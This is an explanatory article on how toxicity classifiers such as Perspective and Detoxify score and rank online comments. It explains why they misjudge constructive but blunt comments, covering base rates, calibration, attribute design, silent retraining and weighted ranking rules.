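# Toxicity classifiers in comment ranking: false positives on constructive speech and the false cues behind them

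## Toxicity scores, constructive comments and false positives

A toxicity score is a number from 0 to 1 that estimates how likely readers are to find a text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Programs called toxicity classifiers produce these scores, and news sites, forums and social networks use them to handle more comments than their staff could read. A site may delete a high-scoring comment, hold it for a moderator, or show it further down the page (down-ranking). It may also move other comments towards the top (up-ranking).

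Rude comments are sometimes useful, which makes it hard to rank comments by toxicity. *Classifying Constructive Comments* (Kolhatkar, Thain and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a reader's comment on a column about Hillary Clinton in the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail. The reader tells people to stop complaining, calls Donald Trump a racist and a buffoon, and describes Clinton as unprincipled and hungry for power. The reader then argues that neither candidate did their gender credit, so next time the woman put up should be plainly better than the man. The researchers label the comment "constructive (toxic)" and place it second on a five-step scale, above an opinion with no reasons and a cheerful note thanking a columnist. A site that sorted these comments by toxicity score alone, lowest first, would probably put the thank-you note at the top and the argument about Clinton near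 the bottom. Where the comment should rank depends on what kind of discussion the site's operators want, which a toxicity score can't determine.

### Definitions

The most widely used definition of toxicity comes from Jigsaw, the Google unit that has run the free scoring service Perspective since 2017. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* describes a toxic comment as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make someone leave a discussion". Perspective also scores narrower properties, called attributes, such as insult, profanity, threat and sexually explicit language.

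The second half of that definition is a prediction about readers, and in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) doubt that it holds in general. They point out that toxic conversations on Twitter tend to have larger and deeper reply trees than other conversations. The same rude comment may therefore draw some readers in while driving others away.

A constructive comment adds something to a discussion, such as reasons, evidence, a solution or relevant experience. Kolhatkar and colleagues based their definition partly on a survey of internet users, who described constructive comments as relevant to the article, aimed at specific points, backed by evidence and meant to create a civil dialogue. In the 12,000 news comments the researchers collected, ratings for constructiveness and toxicity had almost no correlation, even though comments meant to create a civil dialogue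 might be expected to be less toxic.

A classifier learns from many comments that people have marked, for example as toxic or not toxic. Each mark is a training label. The program adjusts its internal settings until its output fits the labels, then scores comments that nobody has marked. A site picks a threshold and treats every comment that scores above it as toxic. Coral's *Toxic Comments*, a help page for a commenting system that many newspapers use, gives a default threshold of 0.8.

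A false positive is a comment that the classifier marks as toxic but human judges say is not, and a false negative is a toxic comment that the classifier misses. Both depend on the human judges, who do not always agree, so some of what counts as classifier error is disagreement between people. Kolhatkar and colleagues report agreement of 0.71 for their own constructiveness labels and 0.59 for an earlier set of toxicity labels, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

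By these definitions, a high toxicity score for the comment about Trump and Clinton is not a false positive, because the comment is rude and most judges would say so. If a site buries it, the classifier has worked and the problem is ranking by toxicity alone. When a polite comment gets a high score because it contains the word "gay", the score itself is wrong. Both kinds of comment end up low on the page, but a better classifier would move only the polite one up.

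### Counting the errors

Suppose a site receives 10,000 comments, of which 500 are toxic. Its classifier catches 80% of the toxic comments and wrongly flags 5% of the others.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Not toxic | 475 | 9,025 | 9,500 |
| Total | 875 | 9,125 | 10,000 |

Of the 875 flags, 475 are wrong. The classifier flags only one in twenty non-toxic comments, but there are nineteen times as many non-toxic comments as toxic ones.

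Google, in its teaching material on machine learning, sets out the standard measures. Precision is the share of flagged comments that really are toxic, here 400 out of 875, or 46%. Recall is the share of toxic comments that the classifier catches, here 400 out of 500, or 80%. F1 combines the two as a harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This classifier's F1 is 0.58. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which stays close to the lower of the two, so a classifier needs to do well on both to get a high F1. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, is a poor guide when toxic comments are rare. The classifier in the example is right 94.25% of the time, but a program that never flagged anything would be right 95% of the time.

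Precision also depends heavily on the base rate, the share of comments that are toxic. If half of the 10,000 comments were toxic, the same classifier would correctly flag 4,000 comments and wrongly flag 250, for a precision of 94%. If only 100 were toxic, precision would fall to 14%. Researchers often test classifiers on collections that contain far more abuse than an ordinary comment section, so published precision figures tend to be higher than the precision in ordinary use.

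*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured how much worse classifiers detect hate speech, a narrower category than toxicity, in randomly sampled tweets than in test datasets. Annotators labelled 240,000 tweets drawn at random from 21 September 2022, across eight languages and four English-speaking countries. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful. The researchers then compared the average precision of publicly available classifiers, which summarises precision over all levels of recall. It was 87.2% on short test sentences written to probe known weaknesses, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets. For Perspective's "identity attack" attribute, it dropped from 58.9% on academic data to 12.3% on tweets from the United States.

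These figures are better than they look, because random guessing would score about 0.7% on the same tweets. The low base rate explains only part of the drop. About a third of the fifty highest-scoring tweets in each sample were offensive but not hateful, so the classifiers were also misclassifying ordinary rudeness as hatred. Precision should drop less for toxicity, because toxic comments are more common than hateful ones.

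Raising a site's toxicity threshold generally produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. Weber, Huber and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Guardians*, found that moderators working with German newspaper comments mainly wanted to miss as little hate speech as possible. False alarms bothered them less because a person would review every comment anyway. The researchers therefore judged classifiers partly by F2, a variant of F1 that gives recall twice the weight of precision. That choice makes sense for a newspaper with a full moderation team, but much less for a site where nobody checks the flags.

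AUC, a common measure that needs no threshold, is the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate. Google's *Classification*, a lesson from the same course, explains it as the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1.0. AUC does not change with the base rate, so it can be high even when precision is low. The classifier in the example would normally have an AUC of at least 0.87, even though more than half of its flags are wrong.

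### Perspective, 2017 to 2026

Much of what researchers know about these errors in practice comes from Perspective. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces the project to a meeting between Jigsaw staff and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. The staff came away convinced that abuse stops people from speaking and that human moderators could not keep up with the volume. Jigsaw launched the service on 23 February 2017, and Nieman Lab (2017) listed The New York Times, The Guardian, The Economist and Wikipedia as its test partners.

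The Times could use it to open more articles to comments. Its moderators read every comment before publication, about 11,000 a day, so the paper allowed comments on only about a tenth of its articles, according to Google's *When computers learn to swear*. A year later, *New York Times* (Adams, 2018), a post on Google's company blog, reported that the paper had tripled the number of articles with comments. But the paper's community editor, quoted in a statement from Jigsaw (2021), put the increase at about a third. The two figures may start from different years. An outside study, *Shifting Gatekeeping Practices and Audience Engagement Under AI-Assisted Comment Moderation* (Rajadesingan), also found an increase, but a smaller one for contentious social issues.

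Other users of Perspective included the newspapers El País and Le Monde, the commenting systems Coral and OpenWeb, and the gaming platform FACEIT. By February 2021 Perspective was handling 500 million requests a day. Hartmann and colleagues give that number as the peak, but Jigsaw's *Supporting Online Conversations at Scale with AI* gives a later figure of almost two billion a day, from over 1,000 partners in 18 languages.

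Researchers also adopted the service, partly because it was free, quick and easy to use. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied it. Many of these used its scores to measure toxicity, for example to compare online communities. Developers of language models used it to filter training text and test their models' output.

Jigsaw will close Perspective on 31 December 2026. Its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* cites advances in AI and "less demand for a standalone tool specific to this area". Jigsaw offers users no direct help in moving to a replacement.

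Classifiers of the same type remain in use. Detoxify, the most popular open-source one, was trained on comments that Jigsaw released for public competitions. According to its documentation, swearing raises the score whatever the author's tone or intent. OpenAI runs a free moderation service that sorts text into a fixed list of categories. With newer models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, the operator describes in words what the model should look for. Some sites and researchers prompt a general language model to rate comments; a model used this way is called an LLM rater. In the German newspaper test, which used mid-2024 versions of each system, Weber and colleagues found that GPT-4o detected hate speech better than either Perspective or OpenAI's moderation service.

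### Removing, queueing and ordering

The harm from a false positive depends on how the site uses the score. If it removes comments automatically, a false positive silences someone. Rieder and Skop note that Jigsaw advised against fully automated moderation because machine learning models will always make some mistakes. FACEIT nonetheless used toxicity scores to issue warnings and bans, and let players appeal to a human moderator.

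Queueing is gentler because a false positive delays a comment and takes some of a moderator's time, but a person can still correct it. The Times used scores to decide which comments its moderators should look at first and to approve those most likely to pass. Coral combined queueing with a warning. A commenter whose text scored above the threshold could rewrite it, and if the new version still scored too high, the system held it until a moderator decided.

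Ordering changes a comment's position but keeps it on the page. Google's launch announcement already suggested that sites could let readers sort comments by toxicity, and Fortune (2017) showed a demonstration in which a slider changed which comments appeared. The social network Bluesky's *Progress Update* (2025) announced a model designed to detect replies that are toxic, spammy, off-topic or in bad faith, and automatically rank them lower in threads, search results and notifications. The replies remain available behind an extra click, which Bluesky (2026) explains as a precaution "in case we get it wrong".

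Bluesky also reports that daily complaints about anti-social behaviour fell by about 79% after the change. The drop is good evidence that users ran into less abuse, but complaints are a poor measure of false positives, because people rarely complain about a good reply they never saw.

What follows is mainly about ranking comments, where mistakes are harder to notice than in the other two uses. A writer whose comment is removed may find out and appeal, and a moderator reviewing a queue reads each comment before deciding. But a writer whose comment drops from third place to fortieth may never learn of it, and no one else has a reason to check.

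The usual error measures are also poorly suited to ranking. Precision, recall and F1 all assume a threshold, but in a list sorted by score, small differences matter too. A comment scored 0.30 appears below one scored 0.20, although no moderator would call either of them toxic. AUC needs no threshold, but it compares only toxic comments with non-toxic ones. In the example above, 9,500 of the 10,000 comments are not toxic, and AUC does not measure how those 9,500 are ordered. A blunt but well-argued comment can therefore rank below an empty pleasantry without lowering any of these measures.

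## How a comment is turned into attribute scores

The meaning of the gap between a score of 0.20 and one of 0.30 depends on how a classifier produces its scores. For Perspective, Jigsaw collected comments, paid people to rate them, turned the ratings into fractions, and trained a model to predict those fractions for new text. Other classifiers of this type work in much the same way.

### Collecting and rating comments

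Jigsaw's first training comments included discussions between Wikipedia editors, according to Rieder and Skop. The New York Times shared an archive of 16 million moderated comments going back to 2007. Perspective's users supplied more, because the service stored the comments it scored unless a site opted out. By 2022 the training set held 38 million records, heavily weighted towards English (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, *A New Generation of Perspective API*, 2022).

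For the first toxicity model, Jigsaw hired raters through Crowdflower, a website for small paid tasks. The raters first took a test on examples with known answers. At least ten of them then placed each comment on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". They also answered five yes-or-no questions about whether the comment was profane, sexually explicit, insulting, threatening, or an attack on someone's identity.

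The number of raters varied between datasets. Jigsaw later released Civil Comments, a large public collection of comments from news sites. According to VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI*, almost 9,000 people rated comments for it. A comment usually went to 3 to 10 raters, although some went to far more.

### Turning votes into labels

In Civil Comments, a comment's label for each attribute is the share of raters who said the attribute applied. If 6 out of 10 raters call a comment toxic, its toxicity label is 0.6. The same comment can have a high label for insult and a low one for threat.

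One comment in the *Civil Comments* dataset on Hugging Face shows how these fractions can differ. The commenter calls a woman a bitch and asks who would read a book by a woman. The comment's toxicity label is 0.830769, which fits 54 votes out of 65. The other labels fit 54 votes for insult, 43 for obscenity, 7 for severe toxicity and only 22, about a third, for identity attack, although the comment disparages women writers.

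Fractions from only a few raters are imprecise. Three raters can produce only four labels: 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1. If 60% of all readers would find a comment toxic, there is still a 35% chance that at most one of three randomly chosen raters would say so, which would give the comment a label of 0.33 or 0.

The fraction also depends on who the raters are. In the survey behind *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives*, participants who identified as LGBTQ+ had 1.64 times higher odds of rating a comment as toxic, with other factors held equal.

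### Training the model

During training, the model reads a comment, outputs a number between 0 and 1, and receives a penalty that depends on how far the number is from the label. Lees and colleagues used a standard penalty called cross-entropy. For a label y and an output p, it is:

penalty = −[y × log(p) + (1 − y) × log(1 − p)]

If the label is 0.6, the penalty is 0.98 for an output of 0.9, 0.69 for 0.5, and 0.67 for 0.6, the lowest possible for that label. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty over millions of comments, so its outputs move towards the share of raters who would say yes. The model's only input is the comment's text. Conversation AI, the Jigsaw research project behind Perspective, described its first toxicity model as scoring text by how similar it was to comments that people had called toxic.

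Early work used a "bag of words", which counts the words in a comment and ignores their order. Such a model gives the same score to "The senator called the voter an idiot" and "The voter called the senator an idiot".

The production models that followed represented each word as a list of numbers, called a word vector, with similar numbers for words used in similar ways. Jigsaw took these vectors from GloVe, an open-source method. According to the documentation of the *peRspective* package, software for using Perspective from the programming language R, the toxicity model fed them into a convolutional neural network. Such a network passes a small window along the text and responds to short phrases as well as single words. It still has trouble with words missing from its vocabulary, such as deliberately misspelled insults.

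In December 2021 Jigsaw introduced a model based on Charformer, which reads text as bytes (roughly, single characters) and has no fixed vocabulary. At each position the model scores blocks of one to four bytes and combines them according to their scores. It then shortens the sequence and passes it to a transformer, the type of neural network used in modern language models. Jigsaw first trained the model to fill in missing stretches of text, using web pages and about 4.6 billion comments and messages. It then replaced the part that generates text with one that outputs a score for each attribute.

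Lees and colleagues tested the new design on comments in which they had swapped letters for lookalikes, such as "@" for "a". It beat the older Perspective model and two other systems at every level of substitution. On ordinary English comments, a larger version of the new model did only slightly better than the old one, with an AUC of 0.977 against 0.974. At launch the new model served only ten newly added languages. English stayed on the older system, but a move was planned.

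### The attributes

A site sent Perspective a comment and a list of attributes, and received a score for each attribute. The definitions below come from the documentation of garak, an open-source tool for testing language models. The last column gives each attribute's status in 2021, when Jigsaw discouraged using experimental attributes on live sites.

| Attribute | What it should detect | Status in 2021 |
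|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comments that are likely to make people leave a discussion | Production |
| Severe toxicity | Very hateful, aggressive or disrespectful comments; less sensitive to friendly swearing | Production |
| Insult | Insulting, inflammatory or negative comments about a person or group | Production |
| Threat | An intention to inflict pain, injury or violence | Production |
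| Identity attack | Negative or hateful comments about someone because of their identity | Production |
| Profanity | Swear words and other obscene language | Production |
| Sexually explicit | References to sexual acts or body parts, and other lewd content | Experimental |
| Flirtation | Pickup lines, compliments on appearance, subtle sexual innuendo | Experimental |
| Attack on author | Attacks on the writer of an article or post | Experimental |
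| Attack on commenter | Attacks on another commenter | Experimental |
| Incoherent | Text that is nonsensical or hard to understand | Experimental |
| Inflammatory | Comments intended to provoke | Experimental |
| Obscene | Vulgar language such as cursing | Experimental |
| Spam | Irrelevant commercial content | Experimental |
| Unsubstantial | Trivial or short comments | Experimental |
| Likely to reject | Comments that New York Times moderators would probably reject | Experimental |

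Insult, threat, profanity and identity attack were also experimental in earlier years, so some older studies relied on versions that Jigsaw had tested less. Jigsaw trained severe toxicity on the same ratings as toxicity, but to pick out the comments that raters had called "very toxic". Rieder and Skop list no yes-or-no question about flirtation, so it is less clear what Jigsaw trained that attribute on.

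The last eight attributes in the table came from the Times archive. Their labels were tags that the paper's moderators had attached to rejected comments years before anyone planned to train a classifier on them. Bassey Etim, a former community editor at the paper, told Rieder and Skop that most rejections carried the single tag "inflammatory", and that finer tags would have been better. "Likely to reject" therefore predicts one newspaper's decisions, including decisions about dull or off-topic comments. Other news outlets still used it to find high-quality discussion. "Unsubstantial" counts shortness as a fault by definition, so it would penalize a one-line correction of a factual error.

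Jigsaw later added bridging attributes, which are meant to identify speech worth promoting. The seven attributes, all experimental, are reasoning, curiosity, nuance, personal story, compassion, respect and affinity. Curiosity covers questions asked to understand another person or idea. Nuance covers comments that include several points of view, and affinity covers references to shared interests or outlooks. Conversation AI also published a set of comments annotated for attributes that tend to go with good or bad outcomes in online conversation.

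The reasoning attribute comes closest to constructiveness, but Jigsaw defined it as making specific or well-argued points without disrespect or provocation. A well-argued comment that calls a politician a buffoon falls outside that definition, so a site that switched from penalising toxicity to rewarding reasoning could still rank it too low.

### What a score of 0.7 means

Perspective's documentation, as quoted in a question on GitHub, described each score as a probability, so a toxicity score of 0.8 for "You are an idiot" meant that 8 out of 10 people would find it toxic. In *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives*, however, only half of the survey participants agreed with Perspective about content it had rated 90% likely to be toxic.

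Part of the gap comes from normalisation. Hartmann and colleagues found in Jigsaw's technical documentation that, for this step, the company adjusted the model's raw scores against a collection in which half of the texts were toxic. The share is far lower in ordinary comment sections. Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, understood the main purpose of normalisation to be keeping a threshold of 0.8 useful after each update of the model.

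Suppose a score of 0.7 is accurate on a collection of 5,000 toxic and 5,000 non-toxic comments, and 1,000 of them score about 0.7. Then 700 of those 1,000 are toxic and 300 are not. So 14% of the toxic comments (700 of 5,000) and 6% of the non-toxic ones (300 of 5,000) get this score.

At these rates, a site with 10,000 comments, 5% of them toxic, would have 70 toxic comments that score about 0.7 (14% of 500) and 570 non-toxic comments that do (6% of 9,500). So about 11% of the comments with this score (70 of 640) would be toxic.

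For a score s and a share b of toxic comments on the site, the general formula is:

probability = (s × b) / (s × b + (1 − s) × (1 − b))

| Score | 1% of comments toxic | 5% toxic | 20% toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1% | 5% | 20% |
| 0.70 | 2% | 11% | 37% |
| 0.80 | 4% | 17% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 8% | 32% | 69% |
| 0.95 | 16% | 50% | 83% |

Where 5% of comments are toxic, a comment must score 0.95 to have an even chance of being toxic. This calculation assumes that the site's toxic and non-toxic comments each resemble their counterparts in the balanced collection. Real sites will differ, so the figures are a rough guide to the size of the problem.

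Vidgen and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with human judgments of 1,000 tweets sent to candidates in the 2017 British general election. The tweets were spread evenly over the range of Perspective scores, and five trained annotators judged each one. A score of 0.7 corresponded to a probability of toxicity of about 0.2. That figure is approximate because the annotators did not agree closely with one another, but the probabilities based on each annotator's judgments were all well below Perspective's scores.

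The researchers then fitted a curve that converts scores into realistic probabilities. On tweets held back for testing, the average squared error fell from 0.25 to 0.06. This kind of correction leaves the order of comments essentially unchanged, because a higher score still means a higher probability, so it doesn't help a site that sorts by toxicity alone. It may, however, change the results considerably if a site sets a threshold or adds several attributes together.

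Scores can also mean different things in different languages. In *Toxic Bias* (2023), Nogara, Pierri and colleagues scored German tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, machine-translated them into English, and scored them again. The median score fell from 0.132 to 0.012. Scores for Italian tweets barely changed after the same process, which suggests that the German drop wasn't simply due to translation removing rudeness. On a page with comments in both German and English, sorting by score would push the German ones down.

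Even an accurate probability measures only how likely a reader is to see a comment as toxic, not how harmful the comment is, so a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a carefully worded serious threat.

### Scores for ordinary prose

RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 dataset built to test whether language models produce toxic text, shows what attribute scores look like on everyday writing. Researchers took about 100,000 sentences from web pages, split each in two, and recorded Perspective's scores for both halves. The examples below come from the dataset's pages on Hugging Face.

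| Text | Flirtation | Threat | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A change that would end a district court trial and open the way to an appeal | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.20 |
| A burger recipe, first half: using the oven time to assemble something | 0.34 | 0.68 | 0.28 |
| The same recipe, second half: condiments and chopped vegetables | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.32 |
| "There is a handy measuring grid" | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
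| A woman quotes her parents, who called her "very stupid to move out" | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.93 |
| A woman describes a man rubbing his crotch on her | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.62 |

The court sentence contains no threat and no flirtation. Its threat score of 0.69 would still classify it as a threat at a threshold of 0.5, and Nogara and colleagues note that researchers usually set toxicity thresholds between 0.5 and 0.7. Its flirtation score of 0.46 is within the range of 0.2 to 0.5 that many plain sentences in the dataset receive on that attribute. A flirtation score of 0.46 therefore doesn't mean the same thing as a toxicity score of 0.46, even though both use a scale from 0 to 1.

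This matters when a site or researcher adds attribute scores together. With equal weight for flirtation, threat and toxicity, the court sentence totals 1.35 and the quoted insult 1.13, so the court sentence would rank lower. The last row of the table shows a worse error. A rule against flirtatious comments would push the woman's report of an assault down the page.

These texts are fragments, which are harder to score than whole comments, and the scores date from 2020 or earlier. The scores are good evidence that an attribute's name does not reliably indicate what raises its score, but they cannot show how often such errors occurred on news sites.

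### Missing context, loose instructions and a length limit

Hartmann and colleagues identify several design choices that limited what the scores could mean. One was that Perspective scored each text by itself, without information about the article, the earlier comments, the writer or the person addressed. "That's a stupid idea" would get the same score whether it was a joke between friends or a reply to someone's account of an illness. The training labels also lacked this context, because raters had judged comments without seeing the conversations. Jigsaw did study the problem, and Perspective API's website describes a dataset whose raters could see the previous comment.

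The raters' instructions were also looser than the public definition, which required a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away. Raters could call a comment toxic if only one of these was true. A rude comment that is unlikely to make anyone leave is therefore toxic under the raters' instructions but acceptable under the public definition. Many rude but constructive comments are of this kind, and the model learned from ratings made under the looser instructions.

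Perspective scored only the first 501 characters of a text, roughly 90 English words, according to tests by Talas and Hutchings (2023) that Hartmann and colleagues report. The official documentation did not mention this limit. The *peRspective package* gives a maximum of 3,000 bytes per request, so a site could send a comment about six times as long as the part Perspective scored. The cutoff may exist because the Charformer model worked with inputs of up to 512 bytes.

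The opening of a long comment decided its score. If a commenter followed an angry sentence with 400 words of evidence, most of the evidence had no effect. Likewise, an insult could go undetected if it came after a long, polite opening. Constructive comments are often long because they give reasons and examples, so the length limit probably affected them more than most.

### Silent retraining

Jigsaw retrained its models from time to time because slurs and coded language change. It announced some updates in an online group but warned that it could not announce them all, and it published no full record of changes. Users could not request an older version, so a comment's score could change from one month to the next even if nobody had edited the comment.

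Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, measured the effect by rescoring RealToxicityPrompts in February 2023. The original scores, from before September 2020, put 21,744 prompts above the 0.5 toxicity threshold, and the new scores put 11,676 above it. The researchers report a 49% fall, although their counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts went from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 went the other way.

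Many of the changes were corrections. The score for a sentence about Semen Padang, an Indonesian football club ("semen" is Indonesian for "cement"), dropped from 0.87 to 0.01, "Are you developing an IoT product" from 0.78 to 0.02, and a plain statement about arthropods from 0.84 to 0.11. Scores rose for swear words inside longer words, such as "fucktons". This pattern would fit a switch from processing text as whole words to processing it as characters, but Pozzobon and colleagues found no announcement that explained changes of this size.

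Although the scores were better, old and new results could not be compared. The researchers also rescored text from 37 language models in HELM, a public benchmark that ranked them by toxicity and was then only about six months old. Rescoring changed the toxicity figures of 13 models and moved 24 in the ranking, including one that rose from 35th place to 23rd.

A site that ranked comments faced the same problem. If it chose a threshold in 2020 and kept it until 2023, it may have been hiding a very different set of comments by the end. Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to check by rescoring old comments. To preserve part of the record, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets.

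### Detoxify and its warning

Detoxify, built by the company Unitary, avoids unannounced changes because anyone can download the model and keep using the same version. It covers seven languages, compared with Perspective's eighteen. Its training labels came from Jigsaw's competitions, so it also reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, including the looser instructions given to raters.

Swearing raises the classifier's score whatever the commenter meant, so "This is a damn good explanation" may score higher than a polite sneer. The classifier's developers also warn of bias against "already vulnerable minority groups", which stems from the training data. A site can test one version of the model for such errors and correct for them, and the correction will keep working as long as the site uses that version.

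OpenAI's moderation service is less stable. Hartmann and colleagues point out that OpenAI can change the model it provides under the name "omni-moderation-latest". With guard models such as Llama Guard, the site writes its own definition instead of inheriting one. But a small change to the wording can change the scores, so the site must record both the model version and the exact instructions.

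## How scores decide which comments are seen

A ranking rule uses a comment's scores to determine whether and where the comment appears on the page. Different rules can produce very different pages from the same scores, and the effect of a false positive depends on the rule.

### Hiding above a threshold

The simplest rule compares one score with a threshold:

hide the comment if t ≥ T

Here t is the toxicity score and T is the threshold. Comments below the threshold stay in the site's existing order, such as newest first.

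Discourse, a company that makes forum software, offers a Perspective plugin with two thresholds. At a score of about 0.85, the plugin prompts the writer to confirm that they want to post, and at about 0.9 it flags the post for moderators. The plugin's documentation gives an example of a false positive, in which someone swears while telling a friend that he loves him. The standard toxicity attribute flags this message at the default settings, but the severe toxicity attribute does not. A forum that tolerates friendly swearing therefore gains more from switching to severe toxicity, for which Discourse considers 0.7 a reasonable threshold, than from raising the threshold for standard toxicity.

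Conversation AI's *conversationai-moderator-reddit* includes a bot that scored Reddit comments as they arrived and acted on them according to rules based on those scores. Perspective is closing, and Discourse's forum advises users to switch to the company's AI plugin, which can be adapted to each community.

Readers can also set the threshold themselves. Jigsaw's *Research* describes Tune, an experimental Chrome extension that let people choose how much toxicity they saw on YouTube, Facebook, Twitter, Reddit and Disqus. A false positive in Tune hid a comment only from readers who had chosen a low setting, and they could raise it again. Fortune reported in 2017 that Jigsaw also planned to detect off-topic and insubstantial comments so that publishers or readers could filter them out.

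Consumer Reports' *Digital Harassment Treating Online Abuse Like Spam* examines a related idea, in which a platform quarantines probable abuse and the recipient decides whether to look at it. Like a spam folder, the quarantine lets people find messages that the classifier has misjudged, but they have to read through real abuse to do so.

### Sorting by one score

Sorting uses the whole range of scores and needs no threshold:

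place comment A above comment B if t(A) < t(B)

The best-documented tool of this kind, Moderator, sorted comments for moderators instead of readers. The New York Times built it with Jigsaw. It showed each comment as a dot on a chart, placed according to the probability that a Times moderator would reject it, and predicted the reason, such as "inflammatory" or "insubstantial" (Etim, 2017, *The Times Sharply Increases Articles Open for Comments, Using Google's Technology*).

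A moderator could read the comments with a 15 to 20% probability of rejection and, if they were acceptable, approve everything from 0 to 20% at once. This saves a lot of reading and is safe as long as the comments below 15% are at least as good as the ones the moderator has checked. Initially, the newspaper prioritised most comments by a "summary score" based on obscenity, toxicity and likelihood of rejection. It also began to approve some comments automatically when the model predicted with very high probability that a moderator would accept them.

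A good comment with a falsely high score was not approved in the batch and had to wait for someone to read it. The newspaper opened its top stories to comments for eight hours on weekdays, so a comment approved in the seventh hour would have missed most of the discussion.

CNN (2017) reported that the Times would open about 25% of its articles to comments at launch and hoped to reach 80% by the end of the year. The share seems to have stayed near 25%. Rajadesingan estimates that in the years after the launch, 27% of articles on contentious social issues and 25% of other articles had comment sections. *The Comments Section*, the Times' current help page, still gives staffing as the reason many articles have none.

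Once a comment is published, people influence whether it stands out more than toxicity scores do. Moderators choose "NYT Picks" for their insight, expertise or personal stories, and "Reader Picks" are the comments with the most recommendations from other readers. To be published, though, a comment must follow the Times's rules, which forbid cursing even when the writer replaces most of the word with dashes. A high "likely to reject" score for a well-argued comment with a swear word in it would therefore be correct, and a more accurate classifier would not get the comment published.

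### Adding and subtracting attributes

A site that wants to reward good comments as well as penalise bad ones can use a weighted sum:

rank score = (w₁ × g₁ + w₂ × g₂ + …) − (v₁ × b₁ + v₂ × b₂ + …)

Each g is the score for a wanted attribute, such as reasoning or curiosity, and each b is the score for an unwanted one, such as toxicity. The site chooses the weights w and v. Comments with the highest totals appear first.

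Suppose a site ranks comments by constructiveness minus toxicity, with a weight of 1 for each. One reader explains with figures why a bus route is losing passengers, and uses a swear word to describe the new timetable. Another calls the article interesting and hopes the service improves. The first comment scores 0.8 for constructiveness and 0.9 for toxicity, and the second scores 0.3 and 0.05:

Reasoned comment: 0.8 − 0.9 = −0.1

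Bland comment: 0.3 − 0.05 = 0.25

The bland comment ranks clearly higher than the other, although its constructiveness score is less than half as high. This result depends on how heavily the site weights toxicity.

| Weight on toxicity | Reasoned comment | Bland comment | Higher on the page |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.10 | 0.25 | Bland |
| 0.75 | 0.13 | 0.26 | Bland |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.28 | Reasoned |
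| 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.29 | Reasoned |

The order changes at a weight of about 0.59. However, a lower weight can also raise the rank of abusive comments. Another reader might make an equally well-reasoned case while abusing the bus driver, and also score 0.8 and 0.9. No choice of weights can separate that comment from the one that swears at the timetable, because both have the same scores.

Converting the toxicity scores into realistic probabilities would also change the order. If 5% of a site's comments are toxic, the rough formula given earlier converts a score of 0.9 to a probability of about 0.32, and a score of 0.05 to nearly zero. The reasoned comment would then total 0.48 and the bland one 0.30, even with equal weights. A careful site would need to check its constructiveness scores in the same way.

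Weighted sums can also count the same feature more than once. A single swear word may raise the scores for toxicity, profanity and obscenity together. If the bus comment also scored 0.9 for profanity and the site subtracted that too, its total would fall from −0.1 to −1.0, even though the comment is no ruder.

### Penalising the highest score

A site can avoid this double counting by using only the highest of the unwanted scores:

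penalty = max(b₁, b₂, …, bₖ)

It can then sort by the penalty alone or subtract it from a score for constructiveness. This rule is good at catching comments that are bad in only one way. A calmly worded threat might score high for threat and low for everything else, so an average over eight attributes would hide it. But a single mistakenly high score is also enough to push a good comment down.

Suppose a site uses eight attributes, and each of them wrongly gives a high score to 3% of good comments. If the errors are independent, the chance that a good comment escapes all eight is 0.97 multiplied by itself eight times:

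share penalised = 1 − 0.97⁸ = 0.216

So the site would penalise about 22% of its good comments, although each of the eight attributes wrongly flags only 3% of them. With six attributes, it would penalise 17%. If the last two attributes were flirtation and sexually explicit, adding them would make the site penalise another 49 of every thousand good comments.

Real errors overlap, which lowers the total. If all eight attributes misfired on the same comments, the site would penalise only 3%. Toxicity, insult and profanity probably share many of their errors, because they react to similar words. Flirtation is likely to share fewer. In the earlier web page examples, half of a burger recipe scored 0.60 for flirtation and 0.32 for toxicity. If a news site adds flirtation to its penalty, almost all of the comments that flirtation wrongly flags may therefore be added to those the site already penalises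 by mistake. The site would catch few pickup lines in return, because its readers rarely post them.

Some tools use both the highest category score and the total to decide whether to flag a text. Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for machine-learning developers, documents a scorer that flags a text if any category score reaches 2 or the total reaches 5. A text that scores 1 in each of five categories is therefore flagged, although no single score would be enough.

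Rajadesingan's study of the Times gives a rough estimate of how often these extra attributes assign high scores to acceptable comments. He used Perspective to score a sample of 60,000 comments on social issues from the three years before the newspaper began working with Jigsaw. Times staff had read and published all of them. The table gives the share that scored above 0.5 on each attribute.

| Attribute | Published comments above 0.5 |
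|---|---|
| Toxicity | 1.9% |
| Spam | 2.5% |
| Obscene | 3.0% |
| Attack on author | 7.0% |
| Incoherent | 18.7% |
| Attack on commenter | 19.8% |
| Unsubstantial | 26.0% |
| Likely to reject | 27.3% |
| Inflammatory | 30.5% |

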